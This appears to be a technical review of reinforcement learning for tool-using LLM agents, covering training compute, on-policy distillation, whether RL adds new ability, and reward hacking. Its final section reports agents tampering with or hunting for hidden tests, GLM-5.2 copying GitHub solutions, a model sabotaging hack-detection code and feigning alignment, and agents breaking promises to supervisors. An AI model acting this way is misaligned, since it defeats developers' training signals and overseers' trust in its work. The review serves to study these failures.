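*MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source training software and reports the two MOLT runs. The 30-billion-parameter tool agent trained on 32 GPUs, making about 25 passes through its 7,500 problems. Its rewards contained at most 23 kilobytes of information in total. Its average score on three maths benchmarks rose from 46.4% at update 50 to 66.4% at update 1,450, but stayed between about 64% and 67% from update 1,000 onward.

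Training can be useful at a much smaller scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on a single machine with four GPUs, using each training question at most once. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward. The two rewards that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers did better than the pass-or-fail reward.

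The largest developers work at a much larger scale. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a guide to the technical report on Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, reports that the model's reinforcement learning used 51 million sandboxes. It describes them as microVMs, small virtual machines that isolate an agent more strongly than ordinary containers do. The number of training episodes may differ, since a run can also use sandboxes for evaluation or replace ones that crash. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek cluster can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at the same time.

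### Returns to more compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the study that introduced the ScaleRL recipe, fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems. With $C$ for compute, the curve is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A change to the training method can therefore help by raising the ceiling or by letting the run approach the same ceiling with less compute.

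These are hard to tell apart early in a run. Suppose a policy starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 1,000 GPU-hours and $B = 1$. It scores 33.3% after 500 GPU-hours, 40% after 1,000 and 46.7% after 2,000, so each doubling adds 6.7 points. A developer who extended that trend would expect 60% after 8,000 GPU-hours, but the curve gives 55.6% and never reaches 60%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most runs end long before performance visibly levels off, so several teams assume a fixed gain each time compute doubles. That formula and one with a ceiling both fit the observed part of a run almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the observed compute for maths, and less reliable for coding and planning, where training is noisier. Even under the more optimistic fixed-gain formula, each further gain of the same size takes twice as much additional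 compute as the last.

### Most of the time goes on generating episodes

In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks. Generating episodes took 81.8% of the run time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as the weight updates. It therefore accounted for about 95% of the GPU-hours of work.

Writing takes most of the time because a model can read a long tool output in one pass but has to run once for every token it writes. In a stretch of generation that Zhu and colleagues measured with a larger model, writing accounted for 3% of the tokens and 74% of the time, and reading accounted for the rest.

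Going from 16 to 24 GPUs for generation cut generation time by only 10.3%, because each GPU had fewer episodes to work on but still had to load the model's weights from memory for every token. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, generation would take longer than the updates, because the turns of an episode have to happen in order.

Running generation and training in parallel saves more. Hu, Li and colleagues completed 12,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.4 times as fast this way, in 68.6 hours rather than the 164.8 needed when the two stages alternated. Accuracy halfway through was nearly identical (48.8% and 48.9%). With a fixed division of GPUs, overlapping two stages can at most double the speed, so the rest of the gain must come from no longer waiting for the slowest episode in each batch.

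The model in that test solved maths problems without tools. If generation takes 82% of the time, as in the software tasks, overlap alone can save at most the other 18%. Not waiting for slow episodes could matter more in those tasks, because agents' episodes vary so much in length. The risk, as described earlier, is that out-of-date episodes make training unstable.

Hardware failures and more urgent jobs also interrupt episodes on large clusters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, explains that restarting these episodes from scratch would waste computation and bias the training data. Short episodes are more likely to finish before an interruption, so they would be overrepresented, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek's system saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from the last one saved. It can also resume without rerunning the agent's earlier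 tool calls.

### Warm starts and task order

A supervised warm start makes each episode more informative. Golubev and colleagues used fine-tuning to raise the success rate from 11% to 20%. If all tasks were equally hard, that rise would increase the information per episode from 0.50 to 0.72 bits, and a rise from 1% to 20% would multiply it by nine.

The team had to run about 72,000 episodes, however, to get enough successful ones for the warm start. A developer with access to a stronger model can get them from fewer attempts. The extra episodes can be worthwhile, since the WildAWM agent ended up worse without a warm start.

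Task order has a similar purpose. *bits per sample* argues that tasks should get harder as the policy improves, so that its success rate stays near 50%. The measured benefit is modest so far, about two points of accuracy in Koyluoglu's maths experiments.

### Reusing old episodes and shared text

With generation taking 95% of the GPU time, training on every episode twice would nearly halve the compute per update. Older reinforcement learning systems routinely reused episodes. An Atari agent, for example, could keep past games in a *replay buffer* and learn from them many times. But according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, replay buffers have done worse than ordinary GRPO on language models. The essay suggests that an Atari agent starts from nothing and can tolerate some bias, whereas a pretrained model is already so finely tuned that most errors in the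 update make it worse.

That is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. Lanchantin and colleagues' maths results suggest that limited reuse can be safe, but they trained on single answers with DPO, which, unlike PPO and GRPO, doesn't depend on importance ratios.

A safer way to reduce computation is to process text that several training examples share only once. An agent may start sub-agents or drop parts of its history, so one episode can split into several sequences with the same beginning. If three sequences share their first 30,000 tokens and then add 5,000 each, processing them separately takes 105,000 tokens, while processing the shared part once reduces the total to 45,000.

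*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes Tree Training, which combines branches that share tokens into a single sequence. The method blocks each token from attending to branches other than its own. Tokens in the shared part get a larger weight in the loss because they count towards several branches. The gradient is exactly the same as if the branches were processed separately, and training ran up to 6.2 times faster.

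This speeds up the weight updates but not the generation of episodes. In a run like the one Zhu and colleagues timed, where updates took 18% of the time, it would save at most 15% of the total. Branching (sampling several continuations from the middle of one episode) would shorten generation, which takes more of the time. It requires an exact copy of the environment at that point, including every edited file and running process.

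### On-policy distillation: a score for every token

The limit of one bit comes from the choice of reward. As *sft v rl* points out, a signal on every token could carry information in proportion to an episode's length. *On-policy distillation* gets such a signal from a teacher, a model that is already better at the task. The student attempts the task itself, and the teacher reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The gap between the two log-probabilities replaces the advantage:

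$$A_t = \log \pi_T(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Take the failed attempt in which the agent understood the empty-table bug but left out the header row. With invented probabilities, the training signal might look like this:

| Token in the attempt | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Distillation advantage | GRPO advantage |
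| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "export", in the search command | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 | −0.58 |
| "if", starting the check for zero rows | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 | −0.58 |
| "return", before writing the header | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 | −0.58 |

GRPO discourages all three tokens equally, while distillation encourages the search and the check and discourages only the early exit that caused the failure. Distillation also needs no group of attempts for comparison, and it still works when every attempt fails.

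The average of $A_t$ over the student's possible next tokens is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$, the negative KL divergence from the teacher. It is zero only when the student and teacher agree, so training moves the student towards the teacher at each point the student reaches. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own episodes instead shows the student how the teacher works, but not how to recover from mistakes that only the student makes.

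In a separate 2025 article on the method, Thinking Machines Lab reported a speed-up of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Such comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

Scoring only the token the student wrote takes little compute but is noisy. Suppose the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The score is then +0.59 or −1.61, depending on which token the student draws. Summing over both possibilities gives the exact divergence, 0.51, every time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the single-token version often made training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the full distributions, with more than 100,000 possible tokens at each position. Storing all those probabilities would take too much space, so the system stores the teacher's last internal state at each position and recalculates the probabilities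 when needed.

### Specialists first, then one model

DeepSeek-V4 and KAT-Coder-V2 both use distillation to merge specialist models. Training one model on all tasks at once is difficult because, according to the KAT-Coder-V2 team, the signals from different kinds of task often conflict. Each specialist therefore goes through its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a single student model then learns from all of them.

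| | DeepSeek-V4 | KAT-Coder-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | More than ten, in areas such as maths and coding | Five: software repair, web pages, terminal, web search and general |
| Reinforcement learning of the specialists | GRPO | A version of GSPO with one importance ratio per turn |
| Signal in the final stage | Distillation alone | Distillation and environment reward together |
| What the teacher scores | Every possible token | The token that the student wrote |

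DeepSeek's previous model finished training with reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but its successor uses distillation from specialist models instead. The loss is a weighted sum of the student's divergences from the specialists, $\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$. The student learns mainly from the specialist that fits the task, such as the maths specialist for maths problems.

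Kuaishou's team kept the environment reward in the final stage. For each task, the best-performing specialist scores the student's tokens, while tests in the sandbox check whether the attempt succeeded. The reward can then correct the specialist's scores when an unusual approach works. The merged model does slightly worse than the separate specialists, according to the report's method section, although the introduction calls the merger lossless.

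Kimi K3 also merges specialists this way, using nine that differ in subject and in how long they reason. GLM-5's team used the method to restore skills that weaken during training. The model goes through reinforcement learning in sequential stages, and a later stage can weaken skills learned in an earlier one, so earlier versions of the model serve as teachers.

All four pipelines still need reinforcement learning to produce the teachers. Distillation alone trains the student to act as the teacher would and doesn't reward it for doing better. If the teacher can't fix the empty-table bug, its scores won't lead the student to a fix, and they will penalize any fix the student finds that has a low probability under the teacher. The scores can also be unreliable in situations that the teacher would never have reached itself. The informed copies in PBSD and AgentOPSD avoid the need for a stronger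 model, but someone has to supply the answer or the written skill. For a task that no available model can do, the remaining signal is whether each attempt succeeded, which provides at most one bit per attempt.

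## How much do agents improve, and is any of it new ability?

Some of the reported gains are large. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks one 14-billion-parameter model completed from a third to more than four fifths. But fine-tuning, better tools or a longer turn limit can also contribute to the gain in a before-and-after comparison. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agent can do something new or only does more reliably what it sometimes managed before.

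### Maths with Python

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 28,740 competition problems, using GRPO without prior supervised fine-tuning. The models could run Python once per answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The larger model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points more than a model trained without Python, or about four of the test's 30 questions. Li and colleagues also report an average of 62.1% on five benchmarks, 14.7 points above Qwen's instruction-tuned model running with Python. But the five scores average 56.1%, which makes the gain 8.6 points. Qwen had already trained that baseline with reinforcement learning, so the gain reflects the difference between two training recipes, not what reinforcement learning adds to a supervised model.

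Over the first 100 updates, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the code ran without errors, although the reward depended only on the answer. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run didn't help the smaller model. Li and colleagues suspect that such a penalty encourages overly simple code. Allowing two runs of Python instead of one added about two points of accuracy and made each update 22% slower.

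### Everyday apps and real repositories

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, the Apple paper that introduced LOOP, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 72 AppWorld tasks. The reward was the share of unit tests that passed. Success on the main test set rose from 39.2% to 71.3%, while fine-tuning the same model on its own successful attempts gave 47.9%. The trained agent beat OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, by nine points. It learned to read an interface's documentation before using it, make fewer unfounded assumptions and recover from setbacks.

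In 2026, Pu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, rewarding only attempts that passed every test. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Turn limit | Main test set | Harder test set, with some new apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 100 | 32.4% (58.9%) | 19.7% (37.7%) |
| Trained | 50 | 79.5% (89.2%) | 54.6% (67.7%) |
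| Trained | 100 | 83.2% (93.5%) | 66.1% (82.5%) |

Doubling the turn limit and nearly doubling the context raised the untrained model's score on the main test set from 22.8% to 32.4%. The trained model was 47 points ahead of that even at the lower limit, so training accounts for most of the gain. The trained model's final score is close to the 83.9% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached in a simple harness. A system that gave Sonnet a tested collection of written skills raised its score to 89.3%, which suggests how much the surrounding program can add without training.

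The size of the gain depended heavily on how Pu and colleagues ran the training. Sampling eight attempts per task instead of 32 lowered the score by 16.4 points, though it also cut total episodes to a quarter. Splitting each batch into two successive updates lowered the score by 17.4 points, and replacing the pass-or-fail reward with partial credit lowered it by only 1.8 points. They ran each variant only once, so the smallest difference may be noise.

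Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on software tasks from SWE-Universe, using each environment's test script as the reward and allowing up to 200 turns per episode. The model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of GitHub issues in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. They report no control run, and because the curve is noisy, its peak slightly overstates the improvement.

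Pu and colleagues report a larger gain on SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen3.5-9B went from 31.3% to 47.9% with the same turn limit. The harness offered only a command line. They excluded all of the benchmark's repositories from the training set to keep the model from practising on the test material.

### How much comes from supervised data?

Chen and colleagues also used their environments to train a different model with supervised learning. A 480-billion-parameter model attempted the tasks under five harnesses, and the team kept 500,000 successful episodes. Training Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, on these episodes raised its score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 31% to over 46%. This gain is larger than the ten points from reinforcement learning, but the models differ, and the supervised one learned from a much larger model. Their flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, scored 75.3%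 on SWE-bench Verified after training on these environments, but there is no score from before that training, so how much either method contributed is unknown.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* separates the stages better. It compares two sets of fine-tuning data for models that solve problems with Python. One contains written solutions in which an editor model replaced some steps with tool calls. The other contains complete episodes of an agent actually using the tool, including its mistakes and corrections.

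| Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2025, with Python | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on edited solutions | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real episodes | 29.8% |
| Real episodes, then a plain version of GRPO | 40.9% |
| Real episodes, then GRPO with a higher clipping limit and a length penalty | 68.1% |

The choice of supervised data made a 26-point difference before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then added 11 or 38 points, depending on the recipe. Qwen's model card lists 47.4% on AIME 2025 for this model without tools or further training. The set-ups may differ, but even the better fine-tuning seems to have lowered the model's score, so part of the later rise may have been recovery.

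### Improvement under random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave researchers a reason to distrust simple before-and-after results. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths with different kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for matching a wrong solution, and 21.4 points with random rewards. The wrong-answer and random rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

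Random rewards don't depend on which tokens the model produces, so the plain policy gradient averages zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in Python code that is never run. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and these answers were correct more often than the others. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve the model.

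ToRL used the same family of models, so its rise in code use may be partly due to this effect. The effect is less of a problem for ToRL's comparison with training without Python, because any such boost could have helped both runs. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included much of MATH-500. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance.

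Random rewards seem unlikely to produce a 50-point gain on AppWorld, where success requires dozens of correct calls, but Pu and colleagues didn't test this in any of their six ablations. A random-reward control would be well worth running for smaller gains on Qwen models.

### Could the base model do it with more attempts?

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. With $c$ successes among $n$ attempts, the standard estimate is

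$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ all fail. The empty-table bug has two passes in eight attempts, so pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is 79% and pass@8 is 100%.

At $k = 1$, pass@$k$ measures how reliably the model solves tasks in a single attempt. As $k$ grows, it approaches the share of tasks that the model can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves each of two tasks 10% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve the second task.

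In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better in maths, coding and visual reasoning when $k$ was small, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as $k$ grew. They conclude that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely and added no new ones.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on a mixture of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. It beat its base model over a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks that the base model never solved. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught a model individual functions for manipulating text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two.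 The model then solved longer combinations than those it had trained on, which supervised training on the same data didn't achieve. Whether combining known skills counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

### Why interaction might change the answer

An agent can use what one action reveals to choose the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so sampling more attempts with one search each does not replace a second search.

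That explains why turns matter, but the base model can take the same turns. Zhang and colleagues' survey cites a 2025 proof by Lin and Xu that tools take a model beyond the limits of text-only reinforcement learning. The proof is about access to tools, so it also doesn't establish what training adds when the base and trained models both have them.

A better argument is that small improvements at each step multiply over a long episode. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. An episode succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and 64 attempts have a 6% chance of including a success. If training raises each step to 80%, an episode succeeds 11% of the time and 64 attempts almost always include a success. The task would look newly solvable on pass@64, but the base model could already perform every step and would solve the task too if given several thousand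 attempts. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts to allow before calling a task impossible.

### Tests on tool-using agents

Zhai and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool covering ten paragraphs per question. They used the same 200 training questions for GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and for supervised fine-tuning on expert episodes. Each model then made 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of search. The table shows how many of 100 questions each model solved at least once.

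| Questions | Base model | Supervised | GRPO | Gained and lost by GRPO against the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the dependent searches, the base model was slightly ahead at one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), and the GRPO-trained model overtook it at about four. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that the agent gained new ability. The evidence is thin, because a split at least as uneven as five questions gained to one lost would occur about 22% of the time if training had no effect. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time, but the decision to pool them was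 made after the fact. The base model may also be able to answer questions it never solved in testing, since a question it answers correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

GRPO differs more clearly from supervised fine-tuning. On the dependent searches, it solved nine questions that the supervised model missed and missed one that the supervised model solved. Imitating a narrow set of expert episodes had also made the supervised model less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, it used an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for GRPO. Zhai and colleagues describe GRPO's effect as shifting probability among strategies the base model already had, which is close to Yue's account of training.

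Two other results also suggest new ability, but neither is conclusive. Pu and colleagues claim that their trained agent gained new ability because it solved 86.9% of the main AppWorld tasks in one attempt, while the base model solved only 58.9% in four. Four attempts are far too few to find the base model's limit, especially since its score nearly doubled between one attempt and four. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, average accuracy and pass@k rose together under two improved recipes, while plain GRPO showed the usual trade-off between them. Whether training adds new ability may therefore depend on the recipe as well as the tools.

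*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) reports the broadest test. It trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with their base models over up to 128 attempts per task. The trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts, on tasks that included coding with test feedback, database queries and tool calls. The same held with GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, and on Terminal-Bench. Unlike in single-answer tasks, the base models did not catch up within 128 attempts.

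### Better steps or better recovery?

The lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows pass@8 for the 4-billion-parameter model at a quarter of the normal turn limit and at the full limit. BudgetMix, explained below, is Zhu and colleagues' remedy.

| Task | Turns | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing a grid (FrozenLake) | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
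| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Coding with test feedback | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same positions and compared their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 42.8% of positions on the grid and 46.8% in the coding task. But when the researchers deliberately introduced an error first, the trained model did better in 65.7% of positions on the grid and 67.3% in the coding task. After such an error, it also finished the grid 51.3% of the time, against 38.6% for the base model. The training seems to have taught these agents to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them.

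The coding result has another possible explanation. Each step's score was the share of tests the submitted program passed immediately, so an agent that submitted a rough draft to see the test results would score lower without having made a bad decision. The grid avoids this problem because Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move.

On Terminal-Bench, the base model assigned the trained agent's single actions an average log-probability of −12.2, close to the −10.3 it assigned its own. Over a whole successful episode, however, the log-probability of the trained agent's text was 228 higher under the trained policy than under the base model. This fits the idea that training links ordinary steps into episodes that the base model would almost never produce. But the 228 gap covers the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so some of it may come from a change in wording.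 The base model could also succeed by writing something quite different.

BudgetMix gives each group of attempts a random turn limit, from 10% to 100% of the normal limit, and states that limit in the prompt. Early decisions matter more when there is less room for retries. BudgetMix added an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the normal limit and about one point at the full limit, across tasks, model sizes and algorithms.

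### Does the skill carry over?

New apps are the easiest case. AppWorld's harder test set includes apps that the agents never used in training. LOOP raised success there from 21.0% to 45.7%, and Pu and colleagues raised it from 19.7% to 66.1% at the same turn limit, a gain nearly as large as on the main test set. The new apps share AppWorld's simulated users, Python interface and documentation style with the training apps, so much of what an agent learns about one app should apply to another.

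Gains also carry over to new collections of similar tasks. Search-R1's average included five question sets not used in training. Zhu and colleagues trained on automatically generated tool environments and tested on BFCL, where the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 rose from 37.8% to 45.0%. The evidence for transfer across subjects is less encouraging. Training Zhai and colleagues' agent on search did not change the number of maths problems it could solve.

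Changing the agent program can help or hurt. Pu and colleagues' agent gained 11.5 points on the harder AppWorld tasks when allowed twice as many turns as in training. In the tests above, cutting the turns to a quarter erased the GRPO agents' lead, even though the prompt stated the limit. A developer who trains with a generous limit and deploys with a tight one may therefore gain little from the training. Pu and colleagues also trained a separate model to fix bugs, and it gained 16.6 points. This shows that the recipe works in both settings, but they didn't test whether the AppWorld agent had become any better at fixing bugs.

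## What does a model learn when it can earn the reward without doing the task?

Suppose the developer of the bug-fixing environment leaves the tests where the agent can edit them. Seven attempts at the empty-table bug fail, and the eighth passes because the agent changed the tests. Under GRPO, the tampering attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 because it is the only pass in eight, and each of the others gets −0.38. The update makes every token of the tampering attempt more likely, including the commands that located the tests, and makes the seven honest attempts less likely.

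This is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. The algorithm worked as designed, since it reinforces an episode based only on its reward, which here was 1.

### How a rare exploit spreads

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how the probability of an episode $\tau_i$ for prompt $Q$ changes in one update. Leaving out sampling noise, the result has the form

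$$\Delta \pi(\tau_i \mid Q) \approx \eta\, \pi(\tau_i \mid Q)\, f_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The term $f_i$ adds up the advantages of the episodes in training, each weighted by its own probability and by how strongly training on it affects $\tau_i$. The change is proportional to the current probability, so a rare behaviour grows slowly at first and then accelerates.

The sum in $f_i$ also includes episodes from other tasks, which probably helps exploits more than real fixes. The edit that handles an empty table helps with only one bug, while looking for the tests can earn reward in any repository that exposes them.

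The acceleration appears in a toy calculation where a single weight controls whether the agent uses an exploit. The exploit always passes the task, and nothing else does. With GRPO, large groups and a step size of 0.1, the exploit's share of attempts takes about 150 updates to grow from 1% to 12.5%, but only about 90 more to reach 87.5%. With groups of eight, growth starts more slowly because 92% of groups contain no exploit when its share is 1%.

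As the exploit spreads, it also raises the baseline for attempts that don't use it. Suppose four of the eight attempts tamper with the tests and pass, and one of the four honest attempts passes too. The mean reward is 0.625. A pass gets an advantage of +0.77 and a failure gets −1.29, so the honest attempts average −0.77. Training discourages honest work on this task even though it sometimes succeeds, because tampering succeeds every time.

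A policy can learn an exploit only if it tries it at least once. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer", since the strategies a model explores early can determine which solution it learns. Longer runs are more likely to include a rare exploit. If the starting policy would try an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 12,800 episodes, like ProCAP's, has a 72% chance of including it. A run of 5.3 million episodes, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would include it about 530 times.

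The figure of +2.65 is specific to GRPO, but the problem also occurs with other training methods. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai trained with a value model, also hacked its rewards. A value model may even reinforce an exploit. Once it has learned that agents usually pass after looking at the hidden tests, it will predict a higher reward at that point, and the step that found the tests will get credit for the increase.

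### A missing bird and borrowed solutions

An agent can earn an undeserved reward without tampering with anything. In the OpenEnv drawing experiment, the policy earned reward for bicycle-like shapes without learning to draw the pelican. A rising reward curve doesn't show whether the model is learning the task or an easier way to earn reward. The OpenEnv maintainers, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, conclude that developers need to inspect the outputs as well as the curve.

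The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, GLM-5.2 downloaded existing solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden evaluation files. Sometimes it found the hidden test cases and then wrote a solution around them. It did this more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1.

The two cases need different solutions. In the drawing environment, the score measured the wrong thing, so isolating the verifier more carefully would not have helped. For GLM-5.2, the tests may have been good measures of a fix that the agent wrote itself, but the agent could also get the answer another way because it had a shell, a file system and a network connection. A model that writes single answers has none of these, so tool use creates far more opportunities for reward hacking.

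### Does the habit reach other behaviour?

A coding model that learns to cheat on tests is a nuisance, but it would be a bigger problem if that training also changed how the model behaves when there are no tests.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model knowledge of certain exploits, either through extra training documents or through the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those exploits. The model learned to use them, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

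Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. The experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to hack. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where the exploits worked, it doesn't measure how often models learn to hack in production training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a tendency more general than cheating. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model, such as a verifier. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that would help the user regardless of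 the grader.

Their method, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changes the belief and watches the behaviour. It goes like this:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents (articles, memos, transcripts) in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each writes code in a given style.

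The documents describe what is preferred but not how an AI model responds, so the model can't imitate them. They are used instead of a simpler statement in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. The opposing preference matters because, in early trials without it, models inferred that if one authority liked a style, the others probably did too.

The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, covering three harmless style choices, both directions, and all six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, while preferences among the other three authorities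 changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened the gap for every pair. But the rise was clear on only some of the evaluations, and the evidence from ordinary agentic programming exercises was mixed.

Another test examined honesty instead of code style. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the agent did so.

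| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the model was already breaking promises and didn't learn to do so from the documents. It mostly stopped once it had learned that the grader cared about honesty. Over the run, whether the model kept its promise came to depend more on what it had learned about the grader. This dependence also grew in a second task, in which the agent is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report.

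Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained specifically to hack rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Both models were more sensitive to the grader after learning to cheat on tests, but the increase was much larger for gpt-oss-120b.

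The method warrants some caution. When the team tested it on models deliberately trained to please one authority, it usually identified the right one. But on three of four evaluations, it measured the model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that model's weak training, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

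*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was the first attempt to repeat the finding elsewhere, and it found no such effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in too many ways to say which difference matters. Still, the result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checked answers will make a model reward-seeking.

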